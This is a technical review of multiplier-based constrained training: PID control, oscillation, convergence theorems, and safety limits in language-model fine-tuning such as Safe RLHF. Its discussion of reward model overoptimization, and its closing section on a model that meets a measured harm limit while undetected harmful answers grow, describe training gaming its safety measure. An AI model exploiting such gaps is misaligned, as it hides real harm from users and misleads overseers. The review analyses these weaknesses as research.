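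Much of the paper concerns momentum, a common way to speed up ordinary training by adding a fraction β of the previous update to each new one. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that momentum on the multiplier is a special case of νPI. For the standard version with step size α, the proportional gain is −αβ/(1 − β)², which is negative for any positive β. The rule therefore raises λ more strongly when the violation is shrinking than when it is growing, which is the opposite of damping. In the undamped worked example, a β of 0.3 increases the growth per turn from a factor of 1.37 to about 1.7. A β of 0.9, a common setting in ordinary training, increases it to about 18 until λ hits zero. Negative momentum gives a positive proportional gain, which fits earlier findings that negative momentum helps in adversarial problems.

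In a test on an image classifier, at most 30% of each layer could remain active. The plain rule cut the layers to between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, which wasted capacity. νPI kept them between 1.7 points below and 0.1 points above, and accuracy on test images rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as a constraint was met also prevented the over-correction, but left some layers up to 1.2 points over the limit. Raising κ_p further also left layers over the limit with νPI, so more damping is not always safer.

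Noise is a bigger problem for a proportional term than for an integral one. If the company's measured rate is typically off by 0.8 points, a K_P of 1,000 passes on an error of about 8 to λ at every update. Sohrabi and colleagues saw this in a fairness task with ten constraints, where PI control without smoothing made the multipliers unstable. With ν at 0.99, the model reduced its worst violation faster than under the plain rule and reached 92.4% training accuracy instead of 89%. But all the constrained runs finished with a worst violation of about 1.7%. The paper suggests that noise in the model's own updates may keep the violation from going lower, in which case no multiplier rule would help.

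When ν is zero and the two gains are equal, νPI becomes the optimistic update, which has convergence guarantees of its own.

### Comparisons that favour PID less

In the October 2025 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues also tested a PI version. The table gives the share of training steps over the limit after the cost first came down to it:

| Task | Plain multiplier | PI version |
|---|---|---|
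| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | never reached the limit |

The PI version was much better on two tasks and slightly worse on a third, and it failed on the fourth. The measure leaves out the first overshoot, however long it lasts, which makes a slow multiplier look better than it is.

The PI multiplier probably changed very slowly. The study used only one PI setting, with both gains at 0.0001, while the plain rule had a step size of 0.035. Taken at face value, these settings mean that an excess of 10 raised the accumulated part of λ by 0.35 per update under the plain rule and by 0.001 under the PI rule. Equal gains also provide little damping. In the worked example, they only just stop the swings from growing, whatever the step sizes. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains 100 or more times as large as the integral gain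 in some of their best-behaved runs. The figures are therefore better evidence about a slow multiplier than about proportional control. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the one most commonly used in practice, so other developers may be getting just as little damping.

The March 2026 revision, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds four tasks in which a robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. It tests each of the eight tasks at two cost limits, with ten runs per method, and reports average cost over the last 5% of training instead of the share of steps in violation. Average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 cases with the plain multiplier and in 7 with the PI version. The plain multiplier's four failures were all small, with average costs between 25.4 and 27.8 against a limit of 25. Some of the PI failures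 were large, including an average cost of 27.5 on Goal1 against a limit of 10.

The paper concludes that neither method is consistently better and that the ranking depends on how much reward the robot gives up to stay within the limit. It also points out that an acceptable average can hide bad runs. On Button1 with a limit of 25, the PI version averaged 24.85 with a standard deviation of 8.39, so many of its ten runs probably finished over the limit.

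*Saute RL* (2022), which trains robots to track how much of their cost allowance remains, also found no significant advantage for PID, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with a plain multiplier, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without it. A controller that acts on the average cost does not directly limit the cost of the worst episodes.

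OmniSafe reports a clearer benefit. Its developers trained several methods on four tasks for 10 million steps, with five random seeds, and plotted the cost of every episode. The plain multiplier produced large swings and extreme violations, and the PID version markedly reduced the extremes. However, the developers removed points more than three standard deviations from the mean before plotting, which weakens a comparison of extremes.

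Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that PID can itself over-correct. It satisfied the limit quickly on simple tasks but alternated between compliance and violation on harder ones, with faster swings than the other methods. They blame the gains, which suit conventional machinery but not a model whose response to the controller keeps changing during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining oscillation to delay and to sensitivity to the gains. They replace PID with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the combined disturbance acting on a system and compensates for it. They report 74% fewer violations in the best case.

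These results support adding a proportional term, but not relying on default gains. The strongest evidence comes from Stooke and colleagues, who varied the gains and saw the effect on each of four tasks. Most of the disappointing results come from studies that tested only one or two settings, and a gain that is too small, too large or too sensitive to noise can cancel the benefit.

### One multiplier for every situation

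PID control uses a single error, and there isn't one when every state has its own limit and a neural network supplies the multiplier for each. A different group, also Zhang and colleagues, found that an existing method for damping a single multiplier did little when applied to such a network and often reduced task performance.

Besides spreading penalties to nearby safe states, such a network tends to lose penalties that are still needed. As the policy improves, it visits dangerous states less often, so the network trains on fewer examples of them.

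The remedy first adds a quadratic penalty of strength ρ. Where a state's constraint is active, the effective weight on its cost is λ + ρ·F, where F is the predicted violation. λ accumulates past violations while ρ·F is proportional to the present one, so the penalty damps the swings as a proportional term would. The software then trains the multiplier network to match max(0, λ + ρ·F) in several small steps. The usual method adjusts the network's parameters directly in response to violations, which can change the multipliers by amounts quite different from those intended.

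The method also raises ρ, up to a cap, while violations remain large. In the experiments it beat the other safe-training methods on both safety and reward. The accompanying proof relies on assumptions that deep networks don't generally meet: that each policy update finds the exact optimum, that the network represents the multipliers perfectly, and that reward and cost have a convenient curved shape as functions of the policy.

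The paper dismisses PID control partly because it often fails to beat the plain update rule, citing Spoor and colleagues. That evidence comes from only one setting of the gains, so it is weak support for the claim.

### Limiting each step instead

Trust-region methods do not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one that data from the current policy still gives good estimates. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches that region for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. CPO solves this problem afresh at each update, so past violations do not build up in a multiplier.

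CPO needs a special recovery step when no policy in the trust region meets the limit, which may happen at the start of training or after a bad estimate. Sun and colleagues avoid this step by allowing violations but penalizing them. In its ideal form, their algorithm never increases the violation from one update to the next, but the practical version relies on approximations.

They also give a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit after one step:

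J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2ε)·γ·δ / (1 − γ)²

The bound applies to a step that meets the limit according to the estimates. ε is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one action. With typical values of 0.02 for ε and 0.99 for γ, the bound allows a violation of 1,980 times δ, so it is far too loose to certify a checkpoint.

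Experimental results are also mixed. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe training methods, found multiplier methods the most effective on safety overall. The CPO family kept its reward high but was less safe on robots with many moving parts. Sun and colleagues tested finished models on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. CPO had an acceptable average cost on four tasks, PID on three and their own method on six. Their method failed on two navigation tasks, where PID had a lower cost. They trained each model with one random seed and varied only the test conditions, so the results don't show how much training runs differ. On one task, the CPO figures match another method's to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

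In each update, projection methods first improve the reward and then move the model to the nearest policy that meets the limit. In OmniSafe's comparison, the projection-based version of CPO violated the limit less than CPO itself but earned less reward. Sun and colleagues also describe the policies from such methods as often too cautious to be useful. All these methods rely on an estimate of the cost near the current policy, so errors in that estimate can still make a model exceed the limit.

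### Judging a method by its best checkpoint

In their 2025 version, Spoor and colleagues question whether training should aim to be smooth. They argue that if violations in a simulator harm nobody, a training method should be judged by its best checkpoint. An oscillating run that produces one excellent compliant model would then beat a steady run that produces only mediocre ones. The argument also has some force for language models, because only the released copy matters. The loss of reward under the fast multiplier also shows that smoothing the cost curve can hurt task performance.

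Relying on an oscillating run to produce one excellent checkpoint moves the difficulty from training to selection. The developer has to find that checkpoint using noisy measurements, and the one that looks best may do so partly by luck (selection bias). Oscillation makes the search harder. In the first cycle of the undamped example, only two checkpoints, at steps 16 and 47, are within 0.035 of the limit, and a developer who saved every tenth step would miss both. In the damped run, every checkpoint from step 42 onwards is that close, so it matters much less which one the developer picks.

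But a damped run settles at the limit, where a small measurement error determines whether a checkpoint appears to comply. In their 2026 revision, Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need to meet. In the damped example, aiming 0.04 below the real limit would make every checkpoint from step 12 onwards comply, but would lower reward by 0.04 once training settles. A developer of a real model would also have to allow for measurement noise and differences between runs, and the standard deviation of 8.39 on Button1 suggests that the allowance could be large.

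## What convergence theorems promise about the final model

Most classical convergence theorems for primal-dual training apply to a mixture policy, which keeps every model that training produced and picks one at random for each task. Under these theorems, the average reward of the models approaches the best achievable, and their average cost approaches the limit or falls below it. The theorems do not cover the last iterate, the single model that exists when training stops.

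Suppose training produces two models with costs of 5 and 15, and the limit is 10. An even mixture has an average cost of 10, so it meets the limit. But if a developer picks one of the two at random and releases it, there is a 50% chance that it exceeds the limit by 5.

As the undamped example showed, the average cost can meet the limit almost exactly while the costs of individual models swing far above and below it. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) object to average and mixture guarantees because they hide this oscillation and overshoot.

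### Why the theorems use mixtures

Guaranteeing a good reward as well as compliance on average is harder. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) prove in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* that a mixture can nearly achieve the best reward while nearly meeting the limit, even when reward and cost are complicated functions of the weights. Their proof assumes a solver that finds a nearly optimal model for any value of λ. No such solver is available for deep networks, so in practice they use ordinary gradient training instead and lose the guarantee.

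They also show that a single model may not be enough. In one of their examples, the best model for every value of λ violates the limit, so training has no point at which it can settle. The small problem from Ramirez and colleagues, minimising cos(x) while keeping sin(x) under a limit, has a similar difficulty. With a limit of 0.5, the best single answer has a cosine of 0.87. An even mixture of the two ends of the range, x = 0 and x = π/2, has an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5. The mixture meets the limit on average and has a lower cosine than any single answer that meets it, but half of its draws have a sine of 1, which is twice the limit.

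This gap disappears in a CMDP small enough to store a separate probability for every action in every state. A single policy can then match the average reward and cost of any mixture by randomising its actions. A good final policy therefore always exists in such problems, but it is difficult to get training to settle on it.

### Why developers rarely deploy a mixture

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give two reasons why mixtures are impractical. The developer has to store every intermediate model, and the guarantee holds only on average over the random draw, so any one model may violate the limit badly. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A mixture of 1,000 such models would need about 14 terabytes, and a service that made a new draw for every answer would have to keep all of them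 ready to run.

If a checkpoint is drawn at random for each answer, the average harmful rate across the draws is the rate that users as a whole experience. For example, if half of the answers come from a model with a harmful rate of 1% and half from a model at 5%, 3% of all answers are harmful. But the developer has to test and maintain every checkpoint in the mixture, and most developers release a single checkpoint to avoid that work.

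Averaging the weights of the saved models gives a single network, but that network is not equivalent to the mixture. A mixture's cost is the average of the models' costs, whereas a network with averaged weights can behave unlike any of the models. For example, a small network can compute |x| by adding two hidden units, one that returns x when x is positive and one that returns −x when x is negative. A second network with the same units in the opposite order also computes |x|. The two networks' input weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the averaged network has input weights of zero and returns zero for every x.

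Cotter and colleagues note that an averaged model could replace the mixture if the problem were convex, which here means that the cost of an averaged model never exceeds the average of the models' costs. Deep networks lack this property. Checkpoints from one run are usually more alike than the two networks above, so averaging them may well work, but the developer has to measure the averaged model's cost.

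### Shrinking the mixture or picking one model

Cotter and colleagues also found a way to make the mixture much smaller. After training, they measure the reward and costs of every saved model, then choose the probability of drawing each one to maximise the average reward while keeping every average cost within its limit. With m constraints, some best solution always uses at most m + 1 models.

The company has one constraint, so it needs at most two models. Suppose its five checkpoints have these helpfulness scores:

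| Step | Harmful rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 4.4% | 7.6 |
| 1,200 | 2.7% | 7.0 |
| 1,500 | 2.1% | 6.9 |
| 1,800 | 3.6% | 7.5 |
| 2,100 | 2.8% | 7.1 |

The best single checkpoint within the limit is from step 2,100. The best mixture takes 60% of its answers from step 1,800, which violates the limit on its own, and 40% from step 1,500. This mixture has a harmful rate of exactly 3% and an average helpfulness of 7.26.

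In one experiment, Cotter and colleagues used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Among people who did, the model had to give each of four groups a positive prediction at least 95% as often as it did overall. Shrinking cut the mixture from 100 models to three and lowered the test error from 14.4% to 14.2%. The three-model mixture met all four constraints on the training data, but on test data the rate of positive predictions was 94.4% of the overall rate for women and 94.9% for Black people. The method pushes average constraint values up to their limits when that helps the reward, so a small difference between training and test data is enough to cause a violation.

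In another experiment, a neural network classified handwritten digits under four kinds of image corruption, and the method kept only one model out of 100. That model's test error was 1.62% to 1.67% on the four sets of images, compared with 1.96% to 2.15% for the full mixture, so a single well-chosen model can sometimes beat the mixture that the theorem covers.

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) compare mixtures with single models directly in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*. To pick the best model from a run, they rank all the saved models by error and again by worst constraint violation, then score each model by the worse of its two ranks. They choose the model with the best score, breaking ties by lower error. No other saved model can then have both a lower error and a smaller worst violation.

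One of their tasks was to predict which bank customers would sign up for a product, while keeping the rate of positive predictions similar across five age groups. With the training method that has the strongest theory behind it, the results on test data were:

| Choice | Test error | Worst constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 9.47% | 0.31 points inside the limit |
| Shrunken mixture | 9.51% | 0.19 points over |
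| Last model | 9.54% | 0.35 points inside |
| Best-ranked model | 9.32% | 0.41 points inside |

The best-ranked model did best on both measures, although with 9,042 test customers the differences in error could be due to chance. With a cruder training method, the last model was useless because it predicted the more common answer for every customer. Its error was 11.4%, compared with 9.55% for the best-ranked model from the same run.

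Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that picking a single model comes with no guarantee. The ranking also doesn't depend on the limit. In the company's run it selects step 2,100, which comes third on both lists. It would select the same checkpoint under a limit of 2.5%, even though that checkpoint's harmful rate is 2.8%.

### Making the last model converge

More recent theorems cover the last iterate itself, and they change the training method to make this possible. Ding and colleagues offer two such methods. One is RPG-PD (regularised policy gradient primal-dual), which adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

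L_τ(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d) + τ · H(π) + (τ/2) · λ²

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. Training maximises over the policy and minimises over λ, so the entropy term pulls the policy towards equal probabilities and the last term pulls λ towards zero. Both terms damp the oscillation, and the bilinear example had no such damping. The distance from the resting point shrinks by a constant proportion per step until the policy and λ are close to it.

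The resting point itself is slightly wrong, however. Apart from an upper cap on λ, the multiplier rule becomes:

λ_new = max(0, (1 − ητ) · λ + η · (J_C − d))

λ now stops changing when the violation equals τλ. If the balancing value of λ is 20 and τ is 0.0001, the harmful rate settles 0.2 percentage points above the limit. Reducing τ makes this error smaller but also weakens the friction, so training needs smaller steps. To get within ε of both the best reward and the limit, Ding and colleagues make τ proportional to ε² and the step size proportional to ε⁴. The number of updates then grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many.

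Their guarantee covers every policy after that many updates, so any later checkpoint could be chosen. They also prove that training with a slightly stricter limit can eliminate the remaining violation.

Their other method, OPG-PD, uses optimistic updates. Each update takes a provisional step based on the previous measurement, measures again at that point, and uses the new measurement for the real step. In its simplest form, the optimistic rule for λ doubles the current excess, subtracts the previous excess, multiplies the result by η, and adds it to λ. A fall in the harmful rate from 5% to 4% therefore leaves λ unchanged. Applied to the multiplier alone, this rule is PI control with equal gains, which provides little damping. OPG-PD also updates the policy optimistically.

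OPG-PD converges to the exact solution because it does not need a regularising term. Its distance from the solution shrinks by a constant proportion per step, but that proportion could be tiny and depends on features of the problem that a developer would not know. The theorem also requires every state to be a possible starting point and all optimal policies to visit any given state equally often. With a discount factor of 0.99 and four actions, the theorem allows a step size of at most about 0.00000006, whereas the experiments used 0.05 to 0.2.

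In a small simulated problem, Ding and colleagues compared both methods with NPG-PD, an earlier primal-dual method, and with PID control. NPG-PD oscillated, and its last policy violated the constraint. RPG-PD oscillated at first and then settled, with slightly less reward because of the regularisation. OPG-PD barely oscillated and reached the highest reward. PID control was also steady but earned much less reward. Every method used the same step size in the main comparison, so it is weak evidence about how well a tuned PID controller would do.

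Ding and colleagues credit ReLOAD, an optimistic method that other researchers published at about the same time, with showing in experiments that the approach works for CMDPs. Its theorem covers the last iterate, but Lu and colleagues list its rate of convergence as unspecified. (Li and colleagues have since adapted optimistic updates to language models.)

### Dual descent and the newest rates

Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which trains the policy at a fixed λ until it is nearly optimal for that λ, then measures the cost, adjusts λ and trains the policy again. Without regularisation, this can fail even in very simple problems, because a tiny change in λ can make the optimal policy change abruptly.

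Their test problem is a bandit, a one-step task, with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The policy may choose the rewarding action at most 30% of the time. If each use of that action carries a penalty of λ, the best policy always chooses it when λ is below 1 and never chooses it when λ is above 1. As with the fixed weights in the undamped example, no value of λ makes the correct 30% the unique best choice.

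With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the best probability of the rewarding action becomes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ))

With τ at 0.01, as in the experiment, this probability falls smoothly from 73% at λ = 0.99 to 27% at λ = 1.01. It passes 30% when λ is about 1.008, so dual descent has a specific value of λ to find. The final policy still randomises between the two actions, but it is a single policy that the developer can store.

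Retraining the policy for every new λ is cumbersome, so Lu and colleagues also analyse a version that makes one policy update per change in λ. Each update starts from the previous policy. If λ changes only slightly, so does the best policy, and one update is enough to stay close to it. This version needs about 1/ε⁵ updates. If the first policy is accurate enough, each later update roughly squares the remaining error (0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001), and only about 1/ε^3.5 updates are needed.

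| Method | Updates needed, ignoring constants and logarithms | Increase when the error is halved |
|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| One policy update per change in λ | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| The same, with an accurate first policy | 1/ε^3.5 | about 11 times |
| Two policy updates per change in λ, with an accurate first policy | 1/ε^2.75 | about 7 times |
| Nearly complete retraining for each λ | 1/ε² | 4 times |

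Retraining almost completely has the best rate, so the appeal of the single-update version is its simplicity. According to Lu and colleagues, 1/ε^3.5 is the fastest proven last-iterate rate for a primal-dual method without a coverage assumption.

Many earlier theorems needed the coverage assumption, which requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state. Language-model training does not normally satisfy it, because training starts from prompts, not from every possible half-written answer. Lu and colleagues still assume that some policy meets every constraint by some margin. This assumption easily holds for the company's 3% rule, since a model that refuses everything has a harmful rate of zero.

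In the bandit experiment, NPG-PD kept oscillating over 1,000 updates, while the single-update method settled near the correct policy. But in a bandit, one update finds the exact best policy for the current λ, so the experiment does not test whether one update is enough in harder problems. Two small grid worlds, with 21 and 25 states, are a better test. There the method converged faster than five earlier last-iterate methods, including RPG-PD and ReLOAD, and did not oscillate. It was tuned over only four candidate settings, compared with 75 for RPG-PD, so more extensive tuning does not explain its advantage.

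### What the theorems leave out

None of these last-iterate theorems covers a deep network trained in the usual way. The strongest results assume a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. Both papers extend their results to log-linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of fixed features, but the features must introduce very little error. For a target error of ε, the error from the features has to be of order ε⁸ for Ding and colleagues and ε⁴ for Lu and colleagues. If ε is 0.01, these are about 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁸. Lu and colleagues leave more general models and large control tasks to future work.

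The main theorems also assume exact values for reward and cost. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) lists the version of RPG-PD that estimates these values from samples as needing about 1/ε¹⁴ samples, or 100 trillion for an error of ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Typical performance may be far better than this worst-case bound, but the bound gives a developer no usable assurance about a run of realistic length.

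The rates also do not give a stopping time. They describe how the number of updates grows as the error shrinks, and they leave out constants that may be very large. A theorem that guarantees only eventual convergence is weaker still because, as Ding and colleagues point out, any amount of oscillation or overshoot may happen first. A developer who stops a run at step 2,100 because the budget has run out therefore still has to measure the model.

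### Average compliance, a compliant final model and compliance throughout

Researchers have proved at least three different things under the heading of constraint satisfaction. A theorem may promise that the average cost over the run is within the limit, that the final policy is within it, or that every policy along the way is. Three invented runs, each with four checkpoints and a limit of 3%, show how these promises come apart:

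| Harmful rates in order | Average complies | Final model complies | Every model complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 1%, 5% | Yes | No | No |
| 7%, 5%, 4%, 2.9% | No | Yes | No |
| 1%, 2%, 2.5%, 2.9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Zero average violation" is especially easy to misread because it means only that the average cost is within the limit. Checkpoints at 1% cancel out those at 5%. Ni and Kamgarpour compare seven algorithms, five of which are guaranteed to comply only on average, some of them only to within ε. RPG-PD is guaranteed to produce a final policy with no violation.

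The remaining algorithm, which Ni and Kamgarpour analyse themselves, promises with high probability that every policy during training will comply. It uses a log barrier in place of a multiplier. In the notation of the running example, with b as the barrier's strength, training maximises:

J(π) + b · log(d − J_C(π))

The logarithm falls without bound as the harmful rate J_C rises toward the limit d. The effective penalty weight on harm is b/(d − J_C), which depends on the current distance from the limit and not on past violations. With b at 0.1 and the limit at 3%, the weight is 5 at a harmful rate of 1%, 10 at 2% and 100 at 2.9%. If the weight that balances helpfulness against harm is 20, the model settles at 2.5%, which loses some helpfulness but keeps a margin below the limit.

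The barrier works only if training starts from a model that already complies, because the logarithm is undefined beyond the limit. It also needs small steps and accurate measurements close to the limit. For a model at 2.5%, an estimate from 500 answers is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, which is more than the model's distance from the limit. Cutting the typical error to 0.1 points would take about 24,000 answers per update. Ni and Kamgarpour put the total at about 1/ε⁶ samples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a leading method that complies only on average. If ε is 0.1, that is 100 times as many samples, ignoring constant factors.

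Only the released copy of a language model has to comply, so the extra effort of keeping the model compliant throughout training may not be worthwhile. Doing so would make choosing a checkpoint easier, though, because the developer could release whichever one was most helpful.

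## Safety constraints in language-model training

The clearest measurements of oscillation come from simulated robots, and the last-iterate theorems do not cover deep networks. Developers of constrained language models use the same kind of multiplier rule, but they rarely publish enough of the training record to show whether the safety cost oscillates.

### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues established the usual design in 2023. They started with Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. With separate rankings, they did not have to weigh a detailed answer to a criminal's question against a safe refusal. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness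 and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model. The cost model gives each answer a number, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. During reinforcement learning, the software updates the language model and the multiplier alternately. In the notation of the earlier sections, the multiplier rule is:

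λ_new = λ · exp(α · λ · (J_C − d))

This keeps λ above zero, but λ recovers slowly once it is small. With α at 0.01 and an average cost 2 units over the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.02, but from 0.1 to only 0.1002. If the cost stays that high, λ takes about 450 updates to get from 0.1 back to 1, compared with 45 under the ordinary additive rule with the same step size. A long period of compliance could therefore leave the penalty for a new violation weak for many updates. Dai and colleagues used an α of 0.04 in their later rounds, which makes recovery four times as fast.

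Two other features probably steady the training. As in the PID method, the software divides the objective by 1 + λ. It also puts half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so the total pull towards the original model does not depend on λ.

Dai and colleagues published curves of the multiplier λ and of a moving average of the cost for the first of their three rounds of training. They use the curves to illustrate that λ shrinks once the model meets the limit, which keeps training from pushing harmlessness too far. But they do not measure oscillation, since they report neither the overshoot nor how often the cost crossed the limit, and a moving average hides short swings.

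The adaptive multiplier outperformed fixed weights. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, ranging from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the rate of harmful responses was 2.45%. The limit on the average cost was zero in the first round and −3 in the other two, so the later models' responses had to be, on average, well on the safe side of the boundary.

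*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that handle images as well as text. It also estimates the cost with a moving average.

### Visible swings in a small dialogue model

The most direct evidence of oscillation in a language model comes from research on a different problem, reward model overoptimization. A reward model only approximates what people want, so training too hard against it can lower the true quality of the output, an effect Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this with constraints. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation. One score measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the line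 had the same intent, such as asking a question. Raising either score improved a separate measure of text quality up to a point and then reduced it, so they set the limits on the scores at these turning points.

Several ways of stating the constraints were compared. The version that oscillated most trained the model to maximise both scores while keeping them below their limits, two contradictory goals. A version that required the scores to equal their targets produced the best text by the end of training. One of its multipliers still oscillated, but with long steady periods in between.

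These swings are visible in plots of individual runs, but the main results average five runs, and Moskovitz and colleagues warn that averaging can hide the swings. If one run is above its limit while another is below, their average may stay at the limit. A smooth average curve is therefore weak evidence that any particular run was smooth.

Another failure appeared when Moskovitz and colleagues ran the equality version three times at triple the normal length. One run became unstable after about twice the normal length, and its wording score fell below the target. A developer who stopped at the normal length would have had no warning of this.

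They also found that multipliers with more momentum tended to stay high too long after the model had met a constraint, which fits the analysis by Sohrabi and colleagues. They kept momentum at 0.1 or lower. The study shows that oscillation occurs in language-model training but does not report the size or period of the swings. Its model was tiny by 2026 standards, and its constraints concerned text quality rather than harm.

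### Forecasts, fixed penalties and a single search

Li and colleagues treat Safe RLHF as one case of a general scheme that alternates between updating the model and the multiplier λ. They point out that such methods have no guarantee that the last iterate converges, even if training could set the probability of every answer directly, because the objective would still be linear in λ.

One remedy is to update both the policy and λ optimistically, as OPG-PD does, using each provisional step as a forecast for the real one. If the company's model has a harmful rate of 4% but the forecast policy has a rate of 2%, λ starts to fall at once, before the model overcorrects. This requires a second policy update in every step.

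If training could set every probability directly, the last policy would converge to the best one that satisfies the constraints. For a neural network, Li and colleagues prove only that the last policy ends up near that optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. That distance could put the released model over its safety limit. The paper's stated contributions are an algorithm and proofs, so it does not measure how much oscillation occurs in language models.

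Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the adaptive multiplier. They maximise:

J(π) − λ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is fixed, and the penalty applies only while the model violates the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For the company with helpfulness scores from 0 to 10, keeping the violation under 0.1 percentage points would take a weight of 10,000, or 500 times the balancing value of 20. The theorem also allows negative rewards, but the proof then appears to require twice the weight. They use a moderate weight that they do not derive from R_max. The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy for the penalised objective, so it does not guarantee that the models they trained meet the bound.

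A moderate weight may still be enough. In the undamped worked example, any weight above 1 makes the limit the best point, which an ordinary fixed weight could not do. But the steps can overshoot. With a weight of 20 and a step size of 0.1, the cost drops from 0.1 above the limit to 1.8 below it in one step, then takes 19 steps to climb back. Violations become rare, but the model is far too cautious most of the time.

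Pandit and colleagues argue that the adaptive multiplier makes training unstable because it guarantees compliance only on average over the run. In their main result, human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This result evaluates finished models, so it cannot show whether the safety cost was steadier during training.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) publish a curve of the multiplier λ in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They began with a model already trained at a fixed λ of 2, then let λ vary for 20 training steps. λ rose while the estimated cost was over the limit and fell once the cost was under it.

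One rise and one fall could be the start of a cycle or the whole of a well-damped response, and 20 steps of a single run are too few to tell which. The theoretical guarantee does not resolve this either, because it covers a mixture of all the policies from the run. The final model was also very sensitive to the limit. When Wei and colleagues loosened it from 1.20 to 1.24, the harmlessness score fell from 10.1 to 7.4 and the helpfulness score rose from 2.4 to 4.1. A small error in the estimated cost could therefore have a large effect on the model.

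A developer can also enforce the limit when the model answers, without changing the model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called LARA. Its most successful form generates several answers from a frozen model and returns the one with the highest r − λ·c, where r and c are the scores from a reward model and a cost model. The developer sets λ once, using a small set of calibration prompts.

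LARA's theory describes a policy that multiplies the frozen model's probability for each answer by exp((r − λ·c)/β) and then rescales the results to sum to one. Here, β is the weight of the KL penalty. Raising λ can never raise this policy's average cost, so a binary search can find the right value. If λ lies between 0 and 40, nine halvings narrow the range to a width of less than 0.1. Each test reweights the same sampled answers, so the search requires no training.

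LARA has no training loop in which constraints could oscillate, so it offers no evidence about how common oscillation is. Choosing the best of several answers is not identical to the reweighting in the theory, so a developer would still need to measure how often the answers that users receive are harmful. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a heuristic with no exact guarantee when the software instead steers the model token by token. They also warn that the calibration may be inaccurate if real users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

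*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses a similar formula in an experiment where the policy chooses between two existing answers. It maximises safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness, reversing the usual roles. The estimated constraint violation fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training data and was zero on the test data. These figures compare the policy only before and after optimisation, so they don't show whether the violation oscillated in between.

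### How a model can meet the limit and stay harmful

All of these methods control a measured cost, which in language-model training usually comes from another model. The cost model in the third round of Safe RLHF correctly classified 85.88% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Training then penalizes the answers that the cost model flags.

Suppose that 10% of the company's answers are harmful before training and the cost model detects 80% of them, giving a measured rate of 8%. Training then lowers the measured rate to 2%, which meets the 3% limit. If the cost model still misses the same answers as before, the true rate is 4%. The cost model now detects only half of the harmful answers, so its accuracy before training was a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

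The true rate of harmful answers could be even higher. If some undetected harmful answers score well on helpfulness, training will make them more common. λ will still fall, because the measured rate is under the limit, and the model would appear stable to a developer watching the curves.

Wei and colleagues estimate cost from a fixed set of 1,024 prompts, each with two labelled answers, and reweight the labels by how likely the current model is to give each answer. This method has a related limitation, because a new kind of harmful answer that is not in the set cannot affect the estimate directly.

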